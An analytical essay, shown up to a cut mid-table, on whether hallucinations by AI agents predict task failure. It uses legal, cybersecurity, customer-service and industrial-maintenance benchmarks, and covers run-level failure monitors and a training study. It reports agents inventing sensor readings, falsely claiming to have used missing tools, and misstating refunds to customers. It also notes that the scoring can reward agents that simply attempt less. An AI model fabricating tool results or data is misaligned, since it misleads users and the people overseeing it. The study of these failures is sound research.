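The larger Qwen model makes these errors less often than the smaller one in every framework, and the two leading commercial models make them even less often. This gives some support to the idea that more capable models hallucinate less as agents. However, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for legal work had a rate of 61%, well below the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate in every framework. GPT-5.4 does much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in LawThinker but slightly worse in Plan-and-Execute, so a model doesn't have a single hallucination rate as an agent.

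When errors in legal content also count, every agent hallucinated in at least 89% of runs. The researchers had kept only those multiple-choice and similar questions that six other models failed on every attempt, and this count includes ordinary mistakes such as a wrong deadline. With rates this close to the maximum, a correlation with success across the 18 agents would be hard to interpret. Even among runs with the right answer, an average of 68% contained at least one error of legal content.

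### Matching the comparison to the decision

Benchmark designers need to compare scenarios to see where agents struggle and whether a question lacks the data or tools to answer it, and the competition's table is good for this. But the table doesn't show whether the hallucination score is redundant. The organisers wanted the six sub-metrics to distinguish one agent from another, so the relevant correlation is across submissions. Although hallucination and completion correlate at −0.98 across scenarios, two submissions could complete the same share of tasks and differ widely in how often they hallucinate.

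A developer debugging an agent needs repeated runs of the same agent on the same scenario. If runs with hallucinations fail more often than runs without them, a hallucination flag is a good way to choose which runs to inspect. This comparison only works on scenarios that the agent completes some of the time, because on the others every run has the same outcome. Scenario averages can still help the developer choose which scenarios to look at first.

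The most useful comparison for a buyer is between models, tested in the framework the buyer intends to use and on the same kind of task. Both scores should come from the same runs. There is little point in calculating a correlation across a handful of candidates, because even an r of −0.80 across six models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to +0.03. The buyer can instead look at the two scores for each candidate and decide how many extra completed tasks would make up for one more invented work order.

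## Counting failures without hallucination and successes with it

A correlation across runs gives one number for two different exceptions: runs that fail without a hallucination, and runs that succeed despite one. A developer who uses hallucination as an alarm would miss the failures that have no hallucination, and would stop some successful runs for nothing. Four counts keep the exceptions apart:

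| | Hallucination flagged | No hallucination flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run failed | a (correct alarm) | c (missed failure) |
| Run succeeded | b (false alarm) | d (clean success) |

A false alarm is false only as a warning of failure. The agent may really have made something up.

Four measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | Share of failed runs with a hallucination |
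| Specificity | d / (b + d) | Share of successful runs without one |
| Positive predictive value | a / (a + b) | Share of runs with a hallucination that failed |
| Negative predictive value | d / (c + d) | Share of runs without one that succeeded |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the flag separates failed runs from successful ones. The predictive values are more useful to a developer who can see the flag but doesn't yet know the outcome.

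### The competition's sample submission

The sample submission that Patel and colleagues published has one run for each of the 11 development scenarios:

| | Hallucination flagged | No hallucination flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 1 |
| Succeeded | 0 | 8 |

Sensitivity is 67% (2/3) and specificity is 100% (8/8). Both flagged runs failed, so the positive predictive value is also 100%. Eight of the nine unflagged runs succeeded, so the negative predictive value is 89%.

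For two yes/no marks, Pearson's r is called phi (φ), and the four counts are enough to calculate it:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 16 / √432 ≈ 0.77

This is the correlation of hallucination with failure. With completion, the sign reverses and phi is −0.77.

If the agent had instead failed only two scenarios, both with a hallucination, and had also hallucinated in one of nine successful runs, phi would be exactly the same, −0.77, but sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 89%. An alarm based on hallucination would then catch every failure but interrupt a run that would have succeeded, whereas in the real submission it misses a failure.

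These figures are imprecise because there are so few runs. The 95% intervals for the real submission are 21% to 94% for sensitivity and 68% to 100% for specificity.

### Failures that look clean

The missed failure is question 10, where the agent failed all five positive checks. Patel and colleagues say this run failed on all six dimensions, but their table lists it as passing on hallucination.

Failures without hallucination were common in the competition. In Q8, for example, 77.5% of runs failed but only 52.0% contained a hallucination, so at least 25.5% of runs failed without one. The failure rate is higher than the hallucination rate in all 22 scenarios. Adding up the differences shows that at least 23% of the failed development runs had no hallucination. In the hidden phase the minimum is 38%, or 25% without Q201, the scenario where every mark is zero.

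At most 77% of the development failures therefore had the hallucination mark. The share is probably lower, because each completed run that contained a hallucination would mean one more failure without one.

Patel and colleagues also counted 36,884 labels that describe what went wrong in the submissions. The ten most common describe these faults:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| No final answer | 3,588 |
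| Poor handling of errors | 2,827 |
| Misunderstanding the context | 1,551 |
| Inaction | 1,089 |
| Fetching the same information again | 792 |
| Poor handling of data | 605 |
| Too little initiative | 583 |
| Task left incomplete | 539 |
| No progress | 418 |
| Too little progress | 374 |

Six of the ten describe an agent that did not act or did not finish. Together they account for 6,591 labels, or 18% of the total. None of the ten mentions invented content, but that may be only because hallucination was already marked separately.

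These are counts of labels, not runs. If the labels cover the same 3,060 runs that were scored, there are about 12 per run, so one bad run could account for several. An agent may also make something up and then stop without an answer. The labels show that agents often failed to finish, but not how many unfinished runs were free of hallucination.

### How the score rewards silence

A judge can flag only what an agent says or does. If the agent stops before claiming anything, the judge has nothing to flag, and the run shows no hallucinations, like a perfect run.

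The composite score turns this into an advantage. In the sample submission, the run on question 10 got nothing right, but its composite of 0 is the highest of the three failures. The other two passed one or two of the positive checks but lost a full point for hallucination, which leaves them at −0.8 and −0.6.

There is a good argument for ranking them this way, since a false answer can do more damage than no answer. But a developer who tries to raise the score may end up with an agent that simply attempts less. Consider two versions of an agent on the same 100 tasks:

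| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 60 | 40 |
| False answer | 30 | 5 |
| No answer | 10 | 55 |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 5% |
| Composite, if all five positive marks equal completion | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Version 2 has a much lower hallucination rate and a better composite, but it completes a third fewer tasks. It might still be the better choice, because in industrial maintenance, avoiding 25 false answers could be worth losing 20 completed tasks. The composite weighs one against the other at a fixed ratio, and readers can't see this trade from the composite alone.

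Reporting the three outcomes separately solves most of this problem. It also lets readers calculate the hallucination rate among answered tasks only, which is 33% for version 1 and 11% for version 2. So version 2 answers fewer tasks, but it also hallucinates less often on those it does answer. Refusals still need to be checked, because declining is the correct answer to some questions, such as a forecast for a chiller that was switched off, and should then count as a success.

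One planning submission in the competition included explicit instructions against hallucination. It scored 71% on the public scenarios and 45% on the hidden ones. Patel and colleagues suggest that such instructions suppress familiar errors while causing new ones, but the evidence for this is thin. An entry with essentially the unchanged starter prompt scored 55% on the hidden scenarios, a difference of one scenario out of 11. Patel and colleagues also don't report how often either entry hallucinated or stopped without answering.

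### Hallucinations in successful cybersecurity runs

The opposite exception, success with a hallucination, is rare in the competition's sample but common elsewhere. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government AI bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The cybersecurity part, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag, for example by decoding a file or exploiting a weakness in a program. The agent succeeds if it submits the right flag, regardless of how good its explanation was.

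The testers ran two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F. Each model attempted 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, ten times per task. With the standard prompt, Model E solved the task in 68% of Intercode runs and about 10% of Cybench runs, and Model F did so in 57% and about 8%.

Seah and colleagues defined a hallucination as incorrect, misleading or unjustified information. They found hallucinations in 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. As a predictor of failure, hallucination therefore had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of only about 52%.

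These percentages are probably averages of group rates rather than shares of all runs. About nine in ten Cybench runs failed, so if 94.7% of failures contained a hallucination, Cybench's overall rate should be about 90%. The reported rate is 70%, which is consistent with giving the successful and failed groups equal weight. Calculating numbers of runs from these percentages would be a mistake.

The labels are also broad, and Seah and colleagues don't fully explain how they assigned them. In one of their examples, an agent tries a flag "as a long shot", which is an open guess rather than a false claim. In a clearer example, an agent describes the output of a program that turns out not to be installed. A separate automated scan for hallucinated solutions alone found them in what the report calls a "large minority" of Intercode runs. The rate under the broader label was 72.7% for the same benchmark.

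Length may explain much of the difference between failed and successful runs. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Suppose that every message has the same chance of containing a hallucination, whatever the outcome. For 47.8% of 28-message runs to contain at least one, that chance must be about 2.3%. The share of 133-message runs with at least one would then be:

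1 − (1 − 0.023)¹³³ ≈ 95%

This almost matches the observed 94.7%, though partly by luck, since real runs vary in length and many messages are tool results rather than claims. But the calculation shows that failed runs could contain more hallucinations simply because they go on longer. Measuring hallucinations per message would help separate the two explanations.

Model F gave up on about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt. Most of these must also have contained a hallucination, because so few of the failed runs had none. In one published example, the agent gave up only after repeatedly submitting the same rejected answer. An abandoned run counts as free of hallucination only if the agent stops before it starts guessing.

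### Why Trajel looks so different

In Trajel, where people labelled runs on the competition's benchmark, Badave and colleagues found hallucinations in only 2.3% of completed tasks.

| | Failed runs with a hallucination | Successful runs with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Trajel | 90.0% | 2.3% |
| Joint exercise, cybersecurity | 94.7% | 47.8% |

The two studies have similar results for failures but very different ones for successes. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because even with only 43 completed runs that have a full set of marks, the 95% interval for Trajel's 2.3% ends at about 12%. A narrow label doesn't explain it either, because it would also have missed many of the failures.

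Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent can submit a wrong flag, see it rejected and try something else. The wrong guess stays in the record but doesn't affect the final result. An agent that invents a sensor reading usually gets no such correction, so the reading is likely to end up in its answer.

The scoring probably matters as well. A flag is scored as right or wrong regardless of how the agent found it, whereas Trajel's completion mark comes from a judge that reads the agent's work and may mark a task incomplete because the work contains a hallucination. That would keep the number of successes with a hallucination close to zero. The number would also stay low if the human reviewers looked less closely at successful runs.

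### Right answers with wrong reasons

For the 18 legal agents in LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues also measured what they call the right-answer-wrong-reason rate, the share of correct answers whose run contains at least one hallucination. This rate equals 1 minus specificity. They could calculate it only for the 1,872 of the benchmark's 3,414 questions that have a fixed answer.

| Error in a run with the right answer | Average | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
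|---|---|---|---|
| Legal content, such as a misquoted statute | 68% | 61% | 78% |
| Process, such as misreading a tool's result | 37% | 7% | 85% |

An agent can easily choose the right option while citing the wrong paragraph of the right article. The questions were also deliberately chosen to be very hard, which probably raises the rates too, since more of the correct answers are likely to be lucky.

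Judging errors may also inflate the 68%. The judge checks for up to 19 kinds of legal error, and one flag is enough to count the run as containing an error. If it wrongly flagged each kind 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would find an error in 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, of flawless runs. Zhou and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions, so mistakes on this scale are possible.

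The process errors are more convincing because their rate varies so much between agents marked by the same judge. GPT-5.4 in the ReAct framework made at least one process error in 8% of its correct runs, while Qwen3.5-9B in LawThinker did so in 85%. A user who saw only the final answers would not see this difference.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied a similar problem in customer service, which they call corrupt success. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers. The benchmark checks mainly whether the task ended in the right state, for instance whether the database shows the correct refund. Cao and colleagues added six checks, and a success had to pass all of them to count as clean:

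| Agent | Setting | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Not all of these violations are hallucinations. Three of the checks cover false statements about the company's rules, data the agent has looked up, and what it has done. The other three cover breaking the rules, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving questions unanswered. In the airline cases that the researchers read by hand, false statements made up 54% of GPT-5's violations, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. The share of successes with a hallucination is therefore likely to be lower than the figures in the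 last column, though still substantial for Mistral.

GPT-5 judged all three agents, including itself, which may partly explain why it appeared to have the fewest violations. The hand check covered all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. It didn't cover the unflagged successes, so the judge may have missed some violations.

The shop results also include a clear exception to the idea that more hallucination means fewer completed tasks. Mistral completed more tasks than Kimi but reported the data accurately in only 59% of runs, compared with 91% for Kimi. A customer could get the correct refund after being told the wrong amount, and the benchmark would count that as a success.

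### The same alarm when failure is rare

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the predictive values depend on how often agents fail. Take the joint exercise's figures, rounded to 95% and 52%, and apply them to 1,000 runs of a weak agent that fails 90% of the time and 1,000 runs of a strong one that fails 10% of the time:

| | 90% of runs fail | 10% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, flagged | 855 | 95 |
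| Failed, not flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Succeeded, flagged | 48 | 432 |
| Succeeded, not flagged | 52 | 468 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 18% |
| Negative predictive value | 54% | 99% |
| Phi, hallucination with failure | 0.48 | 0.28 |

For the weak agent, 95% of flagged runs fail, but so do 90% of all its runs, so the flag adds little. For the strong agent, a flagged run is nearly twice as likely to fail as an average run, but 82% of flagged runs succeed. Stopping every flagged run would prevent 95 failures and lose 432 successes. Asking a person to review them makes more sense, since reading 527 of the 1,000 runs would find 95 of the 100 failures.

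Higher specificity makes a large difference here. With Trajel's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%, about 81% of the strong agent's flagged runs would fail.

Phi also drops from 0.48 to 0.28, although the flag separates failed runs from successful ones as well as before. A weaker correlation in a newer agent may therefore mean only that the agent fails less often. In practice, sensitivity and specificity are likely to change too, for example because a better agent finishes sooner and has less time to make something up. A developer would have to measure both again for each new version.

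## Testing whether hallucination comes before the failure

A leading indicator has to be measurable before the outcome it predicts. The competition's judge assigned the hallucination and completion marks together after each run had ended, so the hallucination mark doesn't meet this requirement. The correlation that Patel and colleagues reported would be the same even if every hallucination had occurred in the last sentence of an agent's answer.

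Trajel's quality marks have the same problem. Badave and colleagues suggest stopping an agent that fails both the clarity and verification checks, since 97.1% of such runs contained a hallucination. But the marks are assigned only after a run has ended, so they can't be used to stop it.

### Where in a run hallucinations appear

In the AgentHallu dataset, Liu and colleagues had annotators mark the step responsible for each wrong answer, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. If an agent misreads a table at step 3 and carries the wrong number through to its answer at step 8, step 3 is responsible, even though steps 4 to 8 also contain the number.

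This definition assumes the order of events that we want to test. Since every hallucinated run in the dataset has a wrong answer, it can't show how often an early hallucination turns out to be harmless. It does show how hard it is to find the step where things went wrong, which an alarm would have to do. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on the dataset's 693 runs:

| Model and method | Responsible step found |
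|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, reading the whole run at once | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole run at once (best of 13) | 41.1% |
| GPT-5, reading one step at a time | 42.7% |
| Tool-use errors only, average of five commercial models | 11.6% |
| Tool-use errors only, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (best of 13) | 19.4% |

Reading one step at a time is the closest to a live alarm, because the model stops as soon as it flags a suspected hallucination, but it used more than three times as many tokens. The low figures for tool use are a concern for industrial agents, which get nearly all their information through tools. Accuracy was also lower on longer runs, averaging 29.9% across three models on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of 11 or more.

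A current monitor would probably do better on ordinary runs. The models date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases, where four models all agreed. They also gave no credit for near misses, although a warning that comes one step late can still be useful. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time.

Trajel includes runs with harmless mistakes as well as harmful ones, and its reviewers noted where each hallucination occurred. The count rises from 36 in the first task, or stage, of a run to 63 in the third, then falls steadily to 9 in the eighth. Badave and colleagues suggest that the risk grows as information accumulates and shrinks as the remaining work narrows. However, they don't report how many runs reached each stage. The first task had 36 hallucinations across 225 runs, or 16 per 100 runs. If only 40 runs reached the eighth task, its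 9 hallucinations would be 23 per 100 runs, a higher rate than in the first.

Trajel also doesn't record when each run began to fail. In the run about Chiller 6, the tool returned an empty result before the agent invented an anomaly. A simple check for empty tool results would have flagged the run one step earlier than a detector for invented findings, which would have flagged it as the user received the answer.

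Hallucinations can also disappear before the end. In an experiment from June 2026, language models were arranged in 500 chains, and each model revised the previous one's answer. In chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. An alarm based on the first answer would therefore have reacted to some claims that later models removed. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though hallucination decreased. An invented sensor reading may be harder to remove than a false sentence, though, because later steps may already have used it.

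### Predicting failure from an unfinished run

If hallucination is a leading indicator of failure, knowing about it partway through a run should help predict how the run will end. Several researchers have tried to predict failure from unfinished runs, mostly using signals other than hallucination.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used benchmarks in which the same agent attempts the same task several times. This let them check whether a monitor can tell a failed attempt from a successful one, or only a hard task from an easy one. One of their datasets has about 80,000 coding runs by Llama 3 models, the family that the competition used. Their monitor looked at signals such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the variety of tools:

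| What the monitor sees | AUC, all runs pooled | AUC, attempts at the same task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Nothing from the run, only how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed | 0.95 | 0.50 |

AUC measures how well the monitor separates failed runs from successful ones. The last row shows that the pooled AUC can be misleading. A predictor that uses no information from the run gets 0.95 because some tasks are much harder than others. When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, two runs picked at random are almost always attempts at different tasks. In these datasets, fewer than 0.07% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUC were between attempts at the same task by the same model.

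Among attempts at the same task, the early signal is weak but gets stronger as the run goes on. It also seems weaker in better agents. In a dataset with 17 models, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, so a warning sign that worked for the competition's old Llama model might not work for a current one.

An agent's uncertainty is more closely related to hallucination, and researchers often use it to detect hallucinations in single answers. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions, and also measured the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Halfway through, no signal predicted failure with an average AUC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. A halfway alarm for confidence below 80% would have been nearly useless,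 because 68% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, compared with about 62% of all runs.

Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach. A false lead at step 5 does little harm if the agent drops it at step 8. Changing direction is harder in command-line tasks, because early actions change files that later ones depend on. In those tasks, confidence had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. The competition's agents may be more like command-line agents, since they wrote the whole plan in advance and passed results from one step to the next. If so, early hallucinations could be more predictive in the competition than in web research, but we can't confirm this from its published scores.

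*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier signal. Simple classifiers, or probes, trained on a model's internal activations could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built similar probes for two other models, but the average AUC was only about 0.51 among attempts at the same task. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks differ. Probes that detect how hard a task is would also explain both. Such probes could save money by showing when to abandon a task the agent is unlikely to complete, but they couldn't tell which attempt at a task was going wrong.

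None of this shows whether hallucination adds anything to simpler signals. The monitor in the table used turn counts and error messages but no hallucination flag, and low confidence isn't the same as making something up. In the 17-model dataset, the failure rate of a model's other attempts at a task gave a pooled AUC of 0.894, and adding signals from the whole current run raised it only to 0.923. A hallucination flag would have to improve on these scores. Even a useful flag might barely change a pooled score, so it needs testing among attempts at the same task.

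### Longer runs have more chances to hallucinate

Run length can make hallucination look predictive when it isn't. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, failed runs may have contained more hallucinations simply because they were longer. The same could be true in the competition, where longer runs also failed more often (success correlated at −0.36 with the number of steps). A hallucination flag could therefore mostly reflect how many steps a run took.

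The link between length and failure also depends on whether we compare runs by the same agent or runs by different agents on the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had found the same pattern in a smaller set of agents and suggested that stopping runs early could save computation. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the agents that succeeded took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6).

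An agent's failed runs are longer because hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures. On any one task, the better agents tend to read more code before editing and test more afterwards, so they take longer and succeed more. A rule that stopped long runs would often stop the most careful agents. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept both the model and the task the same, the length of the run so far predicted the outcome no better than guessing during the first ten turns (AUC 0.50).

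In the competition, length explains little of the difference between scenarios. Questions about forecasting tools took about 6 API calls (requests that the agent's software sends) and work-order questions about 13.5. In the development phase, 13.5% of the runs on forecasting tools contained a hallucination. If each call carried the same risk, that risk would be about 2.4%, and the rate for work orders would be:

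1 − (1 − 0.024)^13.5 ≈ 28%

The actual rate was about 80%. End-to-end questions, which involve several specialist agents, took nearly as many calls as work orders (12.5), yet none had a hallucination rate above 46%. Something about work orders other than the number of calls must be responsible. Length could still matter a great deal between runs of the same scenario, but the published averages don't show how long those runs were.

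### A test with partial runs

A valid test gives the predictor only what a developer could have known at the time:

1. Choose a step k in advance, such as step 5, and count from the start of the run. "A quarter of the way through" doesn't work, because nobody knows how long an unfinished run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that used such fractions. Its AUC was 0.63 at the 25% point but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run visible. The final length alone gave 0.61.
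2. Keep only the runs that are still going at step k. The outcome of the others is already known.
3. Cut off each log after step k before anyone labels the hallucinations. A judge who can see a wrong answer at step 12 may look harder for a mistake at step 3. Expect early labels to be less reliable, since Badave and colleagues noticed that their judge was better at finding hallucinations in later steps.
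4. Fit the predictor on some scenarios and test it on others. In the competition, both versions of a question should go on the same side of the split.
5. Report the AUC among attempts at the same scenario, with and without the hallucination flag, and the number of steps of warning.

Fixing k also removes most of the problem with length, because every run has had the same number of steps in which to hallucinate.

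Here is an invented example with one easy and one hard scenario, where a judge has flagged any hallucination in the first five steps:

| Scenario | Runs still going at step 5 | Later failed | Of these, flagged | Later succeeded | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Hard | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 120 | 60 | 32 | 60 | 10 |

For a yes/no flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With all runs pooled, the flag caught 32 of 60 failures and left 50 of 60 successes alone:

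AUC = (32/60 + 50/60) / 2 ≈ 0.68

The pooled AUC of 0.68 comes mostly from agents hallucinating more on the hard scenario. Within the easy scenario, the AUC is (2/10 + 45/50) / 2 = 0.55, and within the hard one, it is (30/50 + 5/10) / 2 = 0.55. A predictor that ignores the flag and gives every run of the hard scenario a higher risk gets a pooled AUC of 0.83. Using the flag as well raises this only to 0.85.

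If the 32 flagged failures end at step 12 on average, the developer gets an average of seven steps of warning. The other 28 failures come with no warning, so the report should include both numbers. Seven steps may not be enough to prevent the failure if the agent has already made the decisive mistake. Checking later usually improves accuracy but leaves less time to act, and *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a monitor designed to balance the two. Some failures are unpredictable at step 5, however good the monitor is. *PrefixGuard* (2026) gives an example of two runs that begin with the same steps, but one succeeds and the other fails.

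Repeating the test at several steps is useful, but the mix of runs changes as some finish. In the competition, most runs on forecasting tools would probably have finished by step 10, leaving mainly other kinds of question. A change in AUC between steps 5 and 10 could then come from the different questions rather than from better evidence. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for this by following only runs that lasted at least ten turns. The AUC among attempts at the same task still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the signal did get stronger.

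How accurate the warning needs to be depends on how the developer uses it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different quality on recorded coding runs with a fixed token budget. Stopping runs at the fifth turn increased the number of tasks solved only when the AUC among attempts at the same task reached about 0.84 with a large budget, or 0.93 with a smaller one. The flag in the example, with an AUC of 0.55, would be far too weak for stopping runs, but it might still help a person decide which runs to look at first.

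A signal that is available only at the end can still be useful. Li and colleagues compared interrupting an agent to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped with letting it finish and starting again if confidence was low. Starting again gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models they tested and on all three benchmarks. A hallucination check on the finished answer could trigger a new attempt in the same way, even if hallucination is not a useful early warning.

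## Telling a symptom from a separate failure mode

A hallucination that comes before a failure may not have caused it. The agent may have been attempting a question it could never have answered, and the invented detail was just the first visible sign. Testing this requires changing one thing about the agent or the task and checking whether the hallucination rate and the failure rate both change.

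### Four structures and what each predicts

Suppose an agent has to name a sensor on Chiller 6 and makes one up. The invention could relate to failure in four ways:

- **The hallucination causes the failure.** The tool would have returned the right list, but the agent never called it, and later steps use the invented name.
- **A failed step prompts the hallucination.** The tool returns an empty list, and the agent fills the gap.
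- **Something else causes both.** The chiller's records are incomplete, or the question is too hard for the model, so nearly every attempt goes badly.
- **The two are separate.** The agent mentions a non-existent sensor in its explanation, but its answer doesn't depend on it.

Each structure predicts something different when one part changes:

| Structure | If the agent stops making things up | If someone repairs the tool or supplies the missing data |
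|---|---|---|
| Hallucination causes failure | It completes more tasks | Hallucination barely changes |
| A failed step prompts hallucination | It completes no more tasks, but admits the problem | Both scores improve in runs where that step had failed |
| A common cause | It completes no more tasks, but admits the problem | Both scores improve across the whole scenario |
| Separate | Completion doesn't change | Completion improves and hallucination doesn't change |

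More than one structure can apply to the same agent. A common cause can also raise both the task completion rate and the hallucination rate. For example, an agent that becomes more willing to act may complete more tasks and make more things up, which is the reverse of the competition's pattern.

The first experiment is difficult because an invented sensor name can be removed in two ways. If the agent admits that it has no name, the run probably still fails. If someone supplies the correct name, the run may succeed, but only because the agent now has information it lacked. Adding a hallucination is a cleaner test. A researcher could take runs that are going well, insert an invented sensor name halfway through, and let the agent continue. If these runs fail more often than continuations without the insertion, hallucination can cause failure. Qiu and colleagues edited hallucinations into recorded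 runs, but they used the edited runs to test detectors.

### Training that raised success and hallucination together

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that hallucination is a separate failure mode rather than a symptom. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on artificial tasks that require several tool calls. They required the model to write out its reasoning before calling a tool.

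They then tested for hallucination with 296 questions that ask for a tool the model doesn't have. One question asks it to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with an address tool. The original model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Another 296 questions came with only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

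| Version of the model | Reward on tool tasks | Separate multi-turn tool test | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 13.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without written reasoning | 0.28 | not reported | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with written reasoning | 0.45 | 23.5% | 90.2% | 100% |
| The same, plus an instruction | 0.44 | not reported | 87.5% | 98.9% |
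| The same, plus preference training | 0.34 | not reported | 55.8% | 71.4% |

Training with written reasoning doubled the model's reward and made it far more likely to hallucinate when it had no tool. Its score on a standard test of instruction following fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so the model had not simply become worse at following instructions. Training on school mathematics without tools also increased hallucination.

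The second row of the table is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. Both training regimes used the same data, reward and settings, and differed only in whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely associated with the rise in hallucination. However, the model trained without reasoning also learned much less. For every 0.01 of extra reward, hallucination when no tool was available rose by about 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on learning, but one comparison can't establish this firmly.

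One attempted fix, an instruction not to use any tool that wasn't provided, made almost no difference. Preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, worked better. The examples rewarded honesty when a tool was missing and penalised needless refusals when the tool was available. The training undid about 62% of the rise in hallucination but also about 48% of the gain in reward.

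Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from two fixes applied to one small model. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a change to the reward that stopped agents from calling tools they didn't need, without making them less accurate. An unneeded call is a similar kind of overeagerness, though it isn't a hallucination.

The effect was also smaller in large models. With no tool available, the standard version of Kimi-K2 hallucinated 1.0% of the time and the reasoning version 4.4%. For two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters, the rates were 10.8% for the standard model and 17.6% for the reasoning model. The reasoning version did worse in every pair that Yin and colleagues tested, but DeepSeek's reasoning model still hallucinated about half as often as the original Qwen2.5-7B. So reasoning can make a model hallucinate more, even though large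 models hallucinate less than small ones.

### Whether impossible tasks explain the opposite sign

The questions in this hallucination test are impossible to complete because the necessary tool is always missing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the correct behaviour is to abstain. The judge marks a response as incorrect if it contains a hallucination and correct otherwise, so hallucination and success have a correlation of −1 within the test by definition.

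The positive relationship between success and hallucination appears only because Yin and colleagues measured them on different sets of tasks. A model that always attempts a tool call will do better when the right tool exists and worse when it doesn't.

If a benchmark contained both kinds of task, the overall result would depend on the mix. Suppose the solvable tasks are like those in the multi-turn test, where the success rate rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and the impossible ones are like the questions with no tool:

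| Impossible tasks out of 100 | Correct before training | Correct after training | Hallucinations on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.8 | 22.1 | 3.5, rising to 9.0 |
| 30 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 10.4, rising to 27.1 |

Success and hallucination both rise with 10 impossible tasks, but with 30, hallucination rises and success falls, as one would expect from the competition's correlation. The change in success goes from positive to negative at about 15 impossible tasks, even though the model and its training stay the same.

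The 100% hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool may partly reflect the model following instructions. Its prompt tells it to reason and then call functions, without mentioning that it may decline, yet the judge counts any use of the irrelevant tool as a hallucination. The questions with no tool don't have this problem, because their system prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

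The impossible tasks explain the opposite sign, but the result still matters for ordinary work because a solvable task can become impossible partway through, for instance when a tool breaks or returns an empty list. A model trained this way would probably be more likely to make something up at that point. The test has only single-step questions, so it can't show how often this would happen in a long run or whether the agent would recover.

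### A similar trade-off on customer requests

Measuring both scores on the same realistic tasks would give better evidence. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, using an agent that answers customers' questions about a referral programme. They trained versions of a 27-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested each on 500 real conversations. "Precision" rewards claims that the agent's evidence supports, while "coverage" rewards repeating what a human operator told the customer.

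| What the reward measures | Answers with a hallucination | Responses that address the customer's need |
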